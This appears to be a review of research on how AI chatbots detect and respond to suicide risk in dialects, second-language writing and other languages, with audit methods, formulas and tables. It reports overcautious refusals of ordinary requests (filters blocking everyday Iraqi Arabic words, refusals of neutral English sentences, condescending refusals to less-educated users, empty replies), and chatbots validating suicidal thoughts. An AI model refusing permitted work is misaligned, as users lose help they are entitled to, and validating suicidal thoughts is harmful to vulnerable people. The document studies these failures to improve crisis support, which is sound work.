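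The study also can't show how much of the difficulty came from the dialect. It included no calls in Modern Standard Arabic for comparison and didn't measure how often the transcription software made errors. A typical transcript contained more than 700 words of conversation with a trained operator, who had probably asked about suicide directly, whereas a chatbot may have to assess one short message from someone who hasn't been asked.

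*Large Language Models for Mental Health* (Raihan, Puspo and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to contradict the finding about translation. The team tested seven language models on eight datasets of posts in six languages. Four datasets were about depression, in Arabic, Bengali, Russian and Thai, and four were about suicidal thoughts. The team then translated every post into English and back into its original language, and retested the models. The table gives F1 scores for the four suicide datasets when the team instructed the models to reason step by step.

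| Language | Posts | GPT-4o, original text | GPT-4o, translated there and back | Ministral 8B, original text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 14,576 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Portuguese | 3,788 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| Spanish | 1,068 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.21 |
| Thai | 2,400 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.47 |

A large model translated the Lebanese calls into English, and the classifiers worked on the translations. In Raihan and colleagues' study, a much smaller model translated the posts out of their original language and back, and the classifiers worked on the damaged text that resulted. The lower scores in that study therefore do not show that a service should avoid translating messages into English.

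The losses themselves also need checking. With step-by-step instructions, GPT-4o's score fell by exactly 0.07 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by exactly 0.06 on all eight datasets, but the loss from translation should vary between Thai blogs and Portuguese tweets. Raihan and colleagues describe larger losses in Spanish and Arabic, but these scores do not show them.

The results on the original text are more useful. GPT-4o did fairly well in all four languages, while Ministral, a small open model, did badly. Small models can do much better when trained for the task. The creators of the Arabic dataset reported an F1 of 0.96 for a BERT-sized model they had trained this way, higher than GPT-4o's 0.89. The scores are not comparable across languages, because the datasets differ in difficulty and in how people labelled them. Raihan and colleagues list expert labels for only the Portuguese set. None of the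 datasets is in English, so the study does not measure a gap between English and other languages.

### Chats with a German youth helpline

Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings*, tested an older open model, Mixtral-8x7B, on 100 chat histories from krisenchat, a German crisis service for people up to age 25. All the users were female and at least 14. Four of the service's counsellors, trained in psychology, had rated the users' risk, and the team chose 25 histories at each of four levels, from low to very high.

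The model answered 16 questions about each history, such as whether the user felt hopeless or had a suicide plan, and the answers added up to a risk level. The model put 6% of the very-high-risk users in the top category when it got only the questions, and 31% when the instructions also contained examples of correct answers.

These figures overstate the danger somewhat, because a user whom the model rates one level too low may still get help. Rating a user as low risk when their risk is higher is closer to missing a crisis. With the questions alone, the model made this error for 51% of the 75 users above low risk, and it rated 7% of the low-risk users too high. With examples, the miss rate fell to 8% and the false-alarm rate rose to 50%. Balanced accuracy was 71% both times. The examples had much the same effect as a lower threshold, because the model rated more users above low risk but was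 no better at telling the two groups apart.

German may have had little to do with the errors. The study had no English chats for comparison, and the model saw only the passages that search software had selected as relevant to each question. Users at very high risk had typically sent 370 messages, so the software could easily have missed something important. The model also made mistakes of logic that could happen in any language. In one case it wrote that the user had confirmed a suicide plan but still concluded that the user had not explicitly expressed current suicidal thoughts.

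### The same post in English and Chinese

*Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models* (Xu and Hu, 2026) tested GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on the same social media posts in English and in Chinese translation, with instructions in the matching language. The models had to rate each writer's depression as minimal, mild, moderate or severe.

GPT-4o underestimated the severity of 43 posts in Chinese but not in English, and of 11 in English but not in Chinese. For Qwen3, the counts were 46 and 17. The difference between languages was largest for posts whose correct label was moderate or severe, so a service that acted only on severe ratings would probably miss more people writing in Chinese than in English.

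Overall accuracy barely reflected this. GPT-4o chose the right level for 44.6% of the posts in English and 43.3% in Chinese. The figures were close partly because it overestimated the level for more posts in English than in Chinese.

Xu and Hu suggest that attitudes to mental illness differ between the training texts in each language. The models' answers were more stigmatising in Chinese than in English on nearly all the stigma questionnaires they were given. Xu and Hu also tested whether the models could detect stigmatising remarks in conversations. GPT-4o missed 53% of the stigmatising conversations in English and 57% in Chinese, while Qwen3 missed 45% in English and 56% in Chinese.

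The link between these attitudes and the severity ratings is uncertain. On most of the questionnaires, Qwen3's answers changed less between languages than GPT-4o's, but its ability to spot stigma dropped more. Translation may also have softened some of the posts, although a second translation method gave broadly the same pattern.

Both models were trained on a great deal of Chinese, so a shortage of training data is a less likely explanation. However, the posts were originally written in English, and Xu and Hu cite research suggesting that people in China are more likely to describe depression through physical symptoms. A detector for messages originally written in Chinese would have to handle that difference as well as any tendency to rate Chinese text as less severe.

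### Why safety training works unevenly across languages

Developers train chatbots to decline harmful requests, and this training often works less well outside English. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the possible causes. They tested 61 configurations of commercial models on 315 requests in each of ten languages. Each configuration answered every request ten times, which produced about 1.9 million replies.

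The team analysed the replies with item response theory, a method that exam designers use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of a question. The probability of a safe reply is

*P*(safe) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a* × (ability − difficulty)))

where *a* measures how sharply a request separates safer models from less safe ones. Ability is the model's general safety, adjusted for how well it does in that language. Difficulty is the sum of how hard the request is in English, how hard the language is in general and how much harder this particular request becomes in that language. Suppose *a* is 1, ability is 2 and difficulty is 0 in English. The model then replies safely 88% of the time. If another language adds 0.5 and the particular request adds 1.0, the figure drops to 62%.

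Of the 61 configurations, 22 were less safe in English than in languages with little training text. Sixteen of those 22 came from a single family of models, so this is not a general rule, but developers cannot assume that English is the safest language. A second set of requests gave a similar result.

Poor translation explained only about 1% of the variation in the request-specific gaps, although a few serious mistranslations caused some of the largest gaps. Native speakers also reviewed 30 accurately translated requests with extreme gaps and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, such as an idea foreign to speakers of the language or a phrase that sounded less threatening in it. The sample is small, but it suggests that an accurately translated message can still lose its force, which is also a risk with translated idioms.

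In languages with little training text, models were more likely to answer the same prompt safely on one attempt and unsafely on the next. If replies to people in distress vary in the same way, someone could get a poor answer to a message that had previously received a caring one, and a test that tried each message only once could easily miss the problem.

The study's main measure applies less well to crisis detection because it counts refusing a harmful request as safe. A model that refuses more often in a particular language therefore scores as safer in that language, but a refusal may be one of the worst replies to someone who has just written that they want to die.

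## Refusals, replies and referrals after a message is read

A chatbot that recognises that someone is suicidal may still refuse to engage, give the wrong explanation for their distress, leave out the referral or recommend a crisis line they can't use. Researchers have tested replies to crisis messages in some detail, but mostly in standard English. The evidence that refusals vary with dialect or language comes from proxy tasks, such as completing sentences and explaining words.

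### Incomplete referrals after a model recognises the crisis

Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026), in *DistressBench*, tested 25 models on 718 English conversations with simulated users in a suicide or self-harm crisis. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' messages. They also rewrote and extended a checklist that a language model had drafted for most of the conversations. The final checklists have almost ten items on average, each with a weight from 1 to 20 for its importance. A reply's score is

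score = weight of the items it satisfies ÷ weight of all the items

A reply that satisfies items weighted 20 and 12 but misses one weighted 8 would score 32/40, or 80%. Three language models judged the replies by majority vote. They agreed with individual clinicians somewhat more than the clinicians agreed with one another.

The best model, Muse Spark 1.2, scored 88.4% overall, and the median model scored 71.4%. The table shows the median and the highest score for each kind of item.

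| What the checklist asked for | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoid harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Show compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognise the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Give resources the user can act on | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalate | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Include a safety disclaimer | 8.3% | 84.6% |

Disclaimers had by far the lowest median, but this is hard to interpret because the instructions for drafting the checklists called for a disclaimer item in every conversation. Models did best on items that only required them to avoid something, so a test that counts refusals and harmful replies would miss most of the shortfall. The models averaged 70.0% when the user was planning self-harm and only slightly higher, 71.9%, when the user was acting on the plan.

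To separate recognition from action, Rein and colleagues looked only at conversations in which the model had satisfied every item about recognising the crisis. There were 36,337 of these, about two-thirds of the conversations that had items about both recognition and resources. In 12,824 of them (35.3%), the model still missed at least one item about resources, such as a particular crisis service or safety step. The share was 15.9% for the strongest model and 69.6% for the weakest.

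In a sample of 200 conversations with a missed item, 94.5% still included some route to human help, and 77% named a crisis line or an emergency service. If the sample is typical, about 2% of the conversations in which the model recognised the crisis offered no route at any point (0.353 × 0.055). About 6% offered none in the final reply. In some of these, the model had mentioned a service earlier, but a user who reads with difficulty may not find it by scrolling back.

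The 35.3% therefore mostly reflects vague or incomplete referrals. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) found the same weakness in an open-source model, which nearly always encouraged users to seek help but did not consistently name a specific service. Vague advice leaves users to search for services and choose one themselves, which is harder for people who read slowly or are using a second language.

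Rein and colleagues showed 22 of the models their own replies, each beside one that satisfied an item in the clinicians' standard that the model had missed. For 85% of the missed weight, the model could identify the reply that satisfied the item when it saw the item's wording, but did not choose that reply as the better message without that wording. This suggests that many omissions occur because the models' criteria for a good reply differ from the clinicians', though a preference between two finished replies can't show why the model wrote its original one.

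*DistressBench* gives a baseline for fairly ordinary English. Clinicians tried to imitate distressed people's imperfect writing, but the study did not compare this writing with cleaner text or vary the dialect. The referral items are based on US services.

### Silence, mixed messages and banners

One system in *DistressBench* returned no text in 7.5% of conversations. It did so in 34.2% of conversations where the user was becoming more agitated, but in 0.8% of those about planning suicide. Rein and colleagues conclude that its filter was reacting to the wrong signal. Such a filter could be a particular problem for people who write in AAE, because emotion classifiers often label AAE as angry when fluent readers do not. Nobody appears to have tested whether AAE users get more empty replies.

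A reply can contain a referral and still be harmful. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) describes conversations between chatbots and a simulated suicidal teenage girl. Grok 4.3 gave her crisis lines but also validated her suicidal thoughts. A test that only searched replies for a crisis line would have passed this one. Gemini 3.1 Pro called her wish to escape through suicide a "desire for peace" and suggested distractions, with no referral. These are single examples, so they can't show how often either chatbot responds this way.

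In August 2026 Transluce, an AI research organisation, published an evaluation of 77 model versions released between May 2024 and July 2026, based on more than 50,000 simulated conversations with users in mental health crises. Overall, recent models helped users connect with human support significantly more often than older ones did.

Transluce also compared chatbot apps with the versions of the same models that developers use directly, and found that the apps were not generally safer, apart from their banners with sources of help. The banner is therefore an important part of what the app adds. At Anthropic, it depends on a small classifier. If the classifier misses a message because of its spelling or dialect, the user doesn't see the banner and has to rely on the model's reply.

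### When a user states an identity

Some chatbot users mention who they are when they ask for help. *CompAIssionate Other* (Goel, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this changes the reply. It used 654 suicidal posts and 153 posts about other distress from Reddit, and 500 from a second collection about self-harm. None of the posts originally mentioned the writer's race, religion, sexuality, gender identity, disability or immigration status.

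The team then made 16 versions of each post. Fifteen opened with an added sentence, such as "I'm an immigrant": nine gave the writer a marginalised identity, four gave a majority identity such as White or Christian, and two said the writer was a student or a teacher. The remaining version had no added sentence. Six models answered every version. Because the rest of the post stayed the same, any consistent difference in the replies must come from the added sentence.

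The identity added to a suicidal post barely changed whether the models engaged. Refusal rates for marginalised and majority identities differed by at most 2 percentage points in all but one comparison, and no model refused marginalised users more often. Each model's rates of recognising suicide risk and giving crisis resources differed by less than 2 points between the two groups. Recognition differed far more between models. Phi-4-mini, a small open model, recognised the risk about 50% of the time, compared with 96% to 98% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

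The explanation for the distress changed with the writer's identity. In one case, a writer worried about rent, a recent operation and a relationship. When the writer was White, the reply mentioned "financial worries". When the writer was an immigrant, the same model's reply instead mentioned "your immigration status", which the writer had never linked to the distress. The table shows how often the two models with the largest effect attributed the distress to the writer's identity.

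| Model and collection | Majority identities | Marginalised identities | Immigrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Reddit | 0.5% | 4.6% | 14% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, self-harm collection | 0.3% | 8.7% | 34% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, Reddit | 0.5% | 4.8% | 11% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, self-harm collection | 0.2% | 8.9% | 20% |

The effect was much smaller in the other four models, and Phi-4-mini almost never blamed an identity. Across all six, the models blamed an identity more often when the post did not mention suicide. They blamed immigrant status in 14.3% of replies to those posts and 5.1% of replies to the suicidal posts from Reddit. This may matter for people who only hint at suicidal thoughts, because a model that settles on an explanation too early may be less likely to ask what is wrong.

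Immigrants were also among the least likely to get a referral to a service for their group. Fewer than 3% of replies to them included one, compared with 15% to 28% of replies to LGBTQ+ users. For many immigrants, the most useful specialised service would be one in their own language.

Goel and colleagues also tried a system prompt written with a clinician. It distinguishes three levels of concern and includes instructions for acknowledging the disclosure, checking the person's immediate safety and pointing them to support. With this prompt, the models gave crisis resources in 93% to 100% of replies. The share of replies that blamed a marginalised identity fell from 1.9% to 0.3% for the Reddit posts and from 3.6% to 0.8% for the self-harm collection. The models also mentioned identity less overall, which could remove some helpful replies along with the presumptuous ones.

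A language model, GPT-5-nano, labelled each reply by whether it blamed the writer's identity. One of the researchers checked 50 of these labels and disagreed with one. An explanation may be true even if the post does not support it, and Goel and colleagues did not ask users how they felt about such replies.

The study varied only what people said about themselves, using an added sentence in standard English and leaving the spelling and dialect of the rest unchanged. A model may assume that someone who writes second-language English is an immigrant, even if they don't say so. It might then make the same mistaken assumption, and might also understand the message less well. The small differences in refusals and risk recognition don't rule out either problem. Similarly, the good ratings for typically Black names in Törnberg's hiring experiment did not extend to writers of AAE.

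### Two studies of refusals on factual and writing tasks

An older study found a much larger effect of stated identity. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, gave three models multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions, with or without a short biography of the user. Claude 3 Opus refused almost 11% of the questions when the biography described a less educated, non-native speaker of English, and 3.61% when there was no biography. GPT-4 and Llama 3 refused no more often with that biography than without one.

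Claude gave other users correct answers to many of the questions it refused. In one refusal, it said the terminology seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". Poole-Dayan and colleagues found condescending or mocking language in about 44% of the cases they checked for less educated users, and in under 1% for highly educated users.

This is now mainly of historical interest, since much newer models have replaced all three. The questions were also factual, and a language model wrote the biographies, which the researchers acknowledge may have been caricatures. A detailed life story also gives a model much more to respond to than the single sentence Goel and colleagues added, so the two studies do not necessarily conflict.

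Haq and Saldías concluded from their sentence-completion experiment that dialect reduces refusals to nearly zero, but their counts support this only for Singapore English. The table shows how often Google's Gemma 3 12B replied evasively under four of the six conditions, each with about 2,200 prompts.

| How the user asked | Evasive replies |
|---|---|
| Standard English, no stated identity | 95 |
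| AAE instruction, no stated identity | 116 |
| Singapore English instruction, no stated identity | 16 |
| Standard English, user says he is Black | 630 |

Gemma evaded the AAE instruction slightly more often than the standard English one. The fall that Haq and Saldías emphasise mostly reflects whether the user stated an identity. The other two conditions, in which the user said he was White or Singaporean, averaged 424 evasive replies each. Adding any biography seems to have made Gemma more evasive, and saying that the user was Black had the largest effect.

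The refusal results come only from Gemma, because the second model, Qwen3-VL-8B, refused nothing. About 98% of Gemma's refusals were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt, and only 38 were explicit. Asking for more text is an understandable response to an unfinished sentence. In a crisis, a clarifying question can be the right reply to an ambiguous message, so it would be wrong to count every such question as a refusal.

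Because only the instruction was in dialect, the results do not show how Gemma would treat a whole message in AAE or Singapore English.

### Refusals that depend on the language

In other tests, a model refused ordinary text in one language or variety but not in another. *Mizan* (Alseelawi and Aljumaily, 2026) tested 27 systems on Iraqi Arabic and Modern Standard Arabic. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused seven questions about everyday Iraqi words, including the words for "now", "good" and "children". Six of these were among the 50 questions (12%) in the Iraqi comprehension test. It refused nothing in Modern Standard Arabic, and the other 26 systems, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused nothing in either variety.

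The same seven questions were blocked in three separate runs, and each time Anthropic's interface returned only a refusal code with the category "cyber", which covers hacking. Claude Fable 5 answered nearly all the other Iraqi comprehension questions correctly, so it evidently handled the dialect well. The most likely cause of the refusals is a safety filter that misclassified harmless words, although Alseelawi and Aljumaily could not inspect the system.

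They suggest that the developers' safety examples left out Iraqi Arabic, so its ordinary vocabulary looked abnormal. This is plausible but does not explain why the filter blocked these seven questions and accepted the rest. None of the questions was a crisis message, but if the filter blocked such a message, the user would get neither sympathy nor a referral, even though the model could have understood what they wrote.

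*Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Njuguna and Feng, 2026) found the reverse pattern in GPT-5.2. The paper tested the model on 4,900 unfinished sentences about social groups, such as "A [group] is known for...", in English and in a Swahili machine translation. GPT-5.2 refused 169 of the English sentences (3.4%), 104 of them about race or ethnicity, and none of the Swahili ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused nothing in either language.

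The sentences were neutral, so the English refusals were mistakes. Zhang, Njuguna and Feng think GPT-5.2 was reacting to particular English words for groups of people. Native speakers found unnatural phrasing and wrong words in the Swahili translations, and these errors may have weakened whatever triggers the refusals. The experiment is therefore better evidence that refusals depend on wording than that GPT-5.2 treats Swahili speakers more fairly.

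A smaller test in the same paper is closer to crisis detection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified social media posts by whether they described something stressful. Its accuracy was 90.3% in English and 82.3% after the posts were machine-translated into Swahili. Translation errors may explain some of the drop, but a model that refuses less in a language may also be worse at recognizing distress in it.

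### Why the refusals go in opposite directions

These findings need not contradict one another, because a system can refuse for several reasons and nonstandard writing affects each of them differently.

If safety training has linked certain English words to danger, a model may refuse harmless English sentences that contain them. Translation removes those words, so the refusals may stop, which fits GPT-5.2's results in Swahili. A filter trained on few harmless examples of a dialect may instead flag the dialect's everyday words, increasing refusals, as may have happened with Iraqi Arabic. A model can also refuse because of assumptions about the user, as Claude 3 Opus did when it refused a question as too technical for someone.

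These studies also count different events as refusals, so a service could do well by one definition and badly by another. Alseelawi and Aljumaily counted blocked requests with no reply, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues counted any reply that did not choose an answer. Haq and Saldías mostly counted evasions, while Goel and colleagues included generic reassurance that could follow almost any post.

A chatbot should engage with a person who says they want to die but withhold instructions for self-harm, so a lower refusal rate isn't always better for someone in crisis. If a chatbot refuses less often in a particular language because its safety training doesn't work in that language, it may give both support and dangerous information more often. Developers need separate refusal rates for disclosures of suicidal thoughts and requests for self-harm instructions in each language variety. An audit that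 drops refused messages as missing data would hide the difference.

### How hard the reply is to read

A referral helps only if the person can use it. The chance that someone who sends an at-risk message gets help they can use is

*P*(usable help) = *P*(system recognises the risk) × *P*(reply includes a referral, if recognised) × *P*(user can act on the referral, if included)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that these probabilities are 95%, 90% and 95% for fluent English speakers, which gives them an overall chance of about 81%. If the probabilities are 90%, 90% and 60% for people who write in a second language, their overall chance is about 49%. Raising recognition to 95% for the second group would increase that only to about 51%, because many of them still could not use the referral.

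Reading level is one obstacle. The Flesch-Kincaid formula estimates the US school grade someone needs to have reached to understand an English text:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

The sentence "Please consider reaching out to a qualified mental health professional who can provide appropriate support" has 15 words and 29 syllables, which puts it at about grade 13, the first year of university. "You can talk to a trained person tonight, and the call is free" has 13 words and 15 syllables, which puts it at about grade 3, and it gives more information about what will happen.

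No published study appears to have measured the reading level of chatbots' replies to people in crisis. The closest evidence is *Evaluating the accuracy, reliability, and readability of AI chatbots*, which tested four chatbots on 20 questions about postpartum depression. The average reading level of their answers ranged from grade 12.6 for ChatGPT-5 to grade 14.8 for DeepSeek-V3.2. The recommended level for patient information is grade 6, which children usually start at about age 11.

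Newer models may write more simply. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* tested answers about a wrist injury. ChatGPT 5.5 wrote at about a grade 8 reading level and Gemini 3.5 Flash at about grade 11. The topics differ, so this is weak evidence of improvement, and a crisis reply may be simpler than these answers because it has less to explain.

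A reply in plain language can still be empathetic. *Quality, Empathy, and Readability of AI Chatbot Responses to the Survivorship Needs*, a study of chatbot answers to questions from young melanoma survivors, found that chatbots with more readable answers tended to get higher empathy ratings. It compared only a few chatbots, so the link could be due to chance.

The Flesch-Kincaid formula uses syllable counts and sentence lengths, so it scores "hang in there" as very easy, although someone learning English may not know what it means. It also ignores the length of the whole reply. The top model in *DistressBench* wrote a median of 747 words, compared with 320 across the models. At 100 words a minute, a slow pace for an adult, a 747-word reply takes about seven and a half minutes to read.

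Longer replies tended to score higher in *DistressBench*, partly because they had more chances to satisfy an item. When Rein and colleagues adjusted for length, the top model fell to seventh place. The adjustment may be too harsh, since naming a crisis line or making a safety plan takes words. But a developer who aimed only for a high score could produce replies so long that a weak reader never reaches the phone number. The replies may be even harder to follow if the model copies the poor organisation of the user's message, as models did in the FABLE tests.

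### The language of the reply and of the crisis line

People who write in another language need replies and crisis services in a language they understand. *EMPATH* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) presents a test that covers both. A language model plays a user in distress over several messages, and a second model rates the chatbot from 1 to 10 on 19 measures. These include whether the chatbot stays in the user's language and whether it offers crisis services that suit the user's country, which for Mexico means Línea de la Vida or SAPTEL rather than the US 988 line. Some chatbots repeat the same number, so the simulated user may also turn down a service and ask for another.

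Chacón Sartori tested three models in Mexican Spanish and repeated each conversation five times. Claude Opus 4.7 was the most consistent overall, but its score for crisis resources ranged from 2 to 10 in the same scenario, so one simulated user got an almost complete referral and another got almost none.

The study can't show whether Spanish was the cause, because it did not run the English half of the test. It also tested the models without the instructions a company would normally add, and a product for Mexico would probably supply the local numbers. Chacón Sartori works for MindSurf, which has its own emotional-support system, but that system was not one of the three tested.

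*EMPATH* pairs Spanish with Mexico and English with the United States, which leaves out the large group of Spanish speakers in the United States. A Spanish speaker in Texas needs a service that operates in the US and answers in Spanish. A chatbot that guesses the country from the language might give them a Mexican number. One that considers only their location, as Anthropic's published protocol for its banner does, might send them to a service without checking whether it can help in Spanish.

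A crisis line in the right country and language may still not offer that language by the channel the user needs. It might take calls in a language through an interpreter but have nobody who can answer texts in it. A dyslexic person may want to call because writing is hard, while someone who reads a second language better than they speak it may prefer to text. Neither *DistressBench* nor *EMPATH* checks whether the recommended line serves the user's language by both voice and text, and no published study appears to have done so. A chatbot without this information can't warn the user, who may find out only after contacting the line.

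## How to audit crisis detection by group

An audit by group measures whether a system misses more at-risk messages from some writers than from others, and whether it raises more false alarms on their harmless messages. Before collecting data, auditors should decide which groups to compare, which threshold to test and the smallest gap that would matter. If they choose these after seeing the results, they can easily find a gap by chance or explain one away. They should also record the classifier's decision, the chatbot's reply and the referral separately, because each can fail while the others work.

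### Getting the messages

Auditors can use real conversations, pay people from each group to write messages, or have software write or rewrite them.

| Source | Realism | Privacy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | Highest | High risk, because people write about their worst moments | High, because clinicians read many harmless conversations to find one crisis |
| Paid writers | Real spelling and grammar, but invented distress | Low risk if writers consent | Moderate, for recruitment, pay and support |
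| Software | Varies, and speakers have to check it | Low risk if the starting text is invented | Low to produce, higher once people check it |

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. A language model checked each conversation four times for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Psychologists then read only the conversations that the model flagged and Ash's safety classifier had not, about 340 in total.

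The psychologists confirmed 80 cases that the classifier had missed. In 77 of these, Ash's own reply had included crisis resources, so an audit that checked only whether users got a referral from any source would have overlooked those misses. The classifier had caught another 456 of the conversations that the language model flagged. Even if all 456 were real cases, the classifier missed 80 out of 536, or 15%.

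Screening conversations with a language model saves time, but if the model misses distress expressed in a dialect, clinicians never see those conversations and the audit won't reveal the gap. Stamatis and colleagues therefore had clinicians read 600 random conversations without knowing how the software had classified them. The clinicians found signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 6. The language model had flagged all 6, and Ash had given crisis resources in each.

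From this, the team calculated that Ash fails to give needed resources in at most about 0.5% of conversations. But only 1% of the conversations involved any risk, so 0.5% of all conversations would be half of those with any risk. With only 6 cases, the true share of at-risk users who get no resources could plausibly be as high as 46%. Six cases are also too few to divide usefully by dialect or literacy, and the study does not break down its main results by how people write.

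Real conversations contain things a test writer would be unlikely to invent. One user of the Ash chatbot referred to self-harm in a private code they had explained to it earlier. But all the users had agreed to share their data for research, and people who agree may differ from those who don't. Removing names also doesn't fully protect writers whose relatives would recognise their spelling or phrasing.

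Using paid writers avoids most of the privacy problem. An auditor could describe a situation and ask them to write about it as they would text a friend, which keeps their natural spelling, grammar and word choice. The writers should not have to draw on a crisis of their own, and they need to be able to stop and get support.

A cheaper method is to pay speakers to correct text that software has produced. *AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) used this method to build a test of harmful and harmless requests in ten African languages. A language model invented situations for each country and wrote the requests in English, translation software translated them, and native speakers corrected the translations. Speakers also rated whether the situations were realistic. At least 98% of the ratings were favourable for nine of the languages, but only 85% were for Wolof. Without this check,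 an auditor would not have known that the test was worse for Wolof speakers than for everyone else.

### Simulated users

A language model can also play the user through a whole conversation, as in VERA-MH, an open-source test from the US mental health company Spring Health. Bentley, Belli and colleagues checked an early version against clinicians' judgement in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*. Three language models played ten invented people, each with a set level of suicide risk and openness about it. They held 90 conversations with three chatbots, and three clinicians rated each conversation.

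The clinicians rated the realism of the simulated users' communication at 2.89 out of 5 on average, and some said the users repeated themselves. The clinicians' ratings matched the intended level of risk 72% of the time, but matched the intended level of openness only 36.5% of the time. With three levels of openness, about a third would have matched by chance. This is a serious weakness in using the simulation to test how chatbots respond to hints, which they already handle less well than plain statements. Bentley and colleagues have since changed the simulation to reduce repetition. They did not report results by dialect or spelling.

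An easy way to adapt a simulated user to another group is to change a line in its description. Xu and Abdullah (2026) tested this in *Creating Multilingual Mental Health Dialogue Datasets*, using 12 invented patients with different levels of depression. They made American, Chinese, Bangladeshi and Indian versions of each patient by changing only the nationality and language. A chatbot interviewed each version in that version's language. Other language models then read the interviews in pairs and picked the more depressed patient.

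DeepSeek-R1-8B, a small model, picked correctly in 98% of the English pairs and 63% of the Bengali pairs, excluding ties. Xu and Abdullah conclude that changing two details does not reliably preserve the signs of depression. But two larger models got over 90% right on the same Bengali interviews, so many of the signs must still have been there. Much of the small model's drop probably came from its weak Bengali. No clinician or native speaker read the interviews, so the study can't separate flaws in the interviews from errors in judging them. An auditor who relied on the small model could mistake its errors for a chatbot's.

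No single source of test messages is enough. Software can produce enough messages for a quick test, and paid writers can show whether the software's version of a dialect is believable. Real conversations can then reveal kinds of messages that the software and the writers didn't produce.

### Labelling the messages

Whoever decides which messages show real risk needs to understand both suicide risk and the way the messages are written. Few clinicians know every variety that a service's users write in. When no available clinician knows the variety, a fluent speaker can explain what a phrase means and a clinician can then judge the risk. Both should see the surrounding conversation but not the system's score, which could influence them.

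Labelling mistakes can make a detector look better than it is. Suppose a detector misses 20 of 100 at-risk messages in a dialect, and annotators label 10 of those 20 as harmless. The audit then records 10 misses among 90 at-risk messages, a miss rate of 11% when the true rate is 20%. This is most likely when the annotators misunderstand the same expressions that the detector misses.

Auditors should measure how well annotators agree on the labels for each group of users. A common measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The clinicians in the VERA-MH study reached 0.77, although they all worked for Spring Health and had trained together. If alpha is much lower for one group, the error rates measured for that group are less trustworthy.

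High agreement among annotators can also be misleading. When annotators for an African language disagreed too often, Azime and colleagues asked them to review their labels, without saying which ones were in dispute. After the review, all three annotators agreed in about 99% of cases on whether a request was harmful. Some of the earlier disagreement may have come from ambiguous requests. For crisis messages, it would be better to keep the original labels and report the disputed cases separately.

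### Checking an automated judge

Chatbots' replies also need scoring, and most auditors use a language model for this because clinicians can't read tens of thousands of replies. In the VERA-MH study, the main automated judge agreed well overall with the clinicians' majority view (alpha 0.81), but the four judges tested detected only 77% to 85% of the failures that clinicians considered potentially very harmful.

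If a judge is worse at recognising failures for one group, an audit can make that group appear to get better service than others. Suppose 20% of replies are harmful for both standard English and dialect users, and the judge catches 85% of the harmful replies in standard English but 70% in the dialect. The audit will report 17% harmful replies for standard English users and 14% for dialect users.

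A language model used as a judge sometimes fails to return a verdict. Before choosing a judge, Azime and colleagues asked three models to assess replies to harmful and harmless requests. The table shows how often each model's assessment still failed or was blocked after up to three retries.

| Judge | Harmful requests: English / African languages | Harmless requests: English / African languages |
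|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 63% / 71% | 3% / 11% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% / 36% | 0% / 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.1% / 0.1% | 0% / 0% |

The judges' own safety systems seem to have reacted to the text the judges were supposed to assess. Gemini's result is the most likely to mislead an auditor, because a trial run in English would have found few problems. If the auditor then dropped the blocked cases, more than a third of the harmful requests in African languages would be missing from the results.

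The team chose GPT-5.6 Sol and had people check samples of its labels in three languages. They agreed with at least 92% of the labels in Amharic and Swahili, but only 87% to 90% in Yoruba. A judge that always answers can therefore still be less accurate in some languages. AfriGuard has no separate category for self-harm, so these figures do not show how often the judges would fail on crisis messages. An auditor can find out by counting failures for each group and having fluent readers check a sample from every group, including replies that the judge passed.

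### Measuring the two gaps

With labelled messages, an auditor can compare each group with the standard written form:

detection gap = detection rate for the standard form − detection rate for the group

false-alarm gap = false-alarm rate for the group − false-alarm rate for the standard form

The detection rate is 1 minus the miss rate. Both gaps are positive when the group gets worse service. A system satisfies a criterion called equalised odds when both gaps are zero:

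*P*(flagged | at risk, group) = *P*(flagged | at risk, standard form)

*P*(flagged | not at risk, group) = *P*(flagged | not at risk, standard form)

The vertical bar means "given that". A system could meet this standard by serving everyone equally badly, so auditors should publish the error rates as well as the gaps between groups.

Overall accuracy, the share of all messages that the system classifies correctly, can hide both gaps. The figures below are invented and cover 10,000 messages in each form, 100 of them at risk.

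| | Standard form | Dialect |
|---|---|---|
| At-risk messages caught | 90 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| False alarms | 495 of 9,900 | 465 of 9,900 |
| Miss rate | 10% | 40% |
| False-alarm rate | 5.0% | 4.7% |
| Accuracy | 94.95% | 94.95% |

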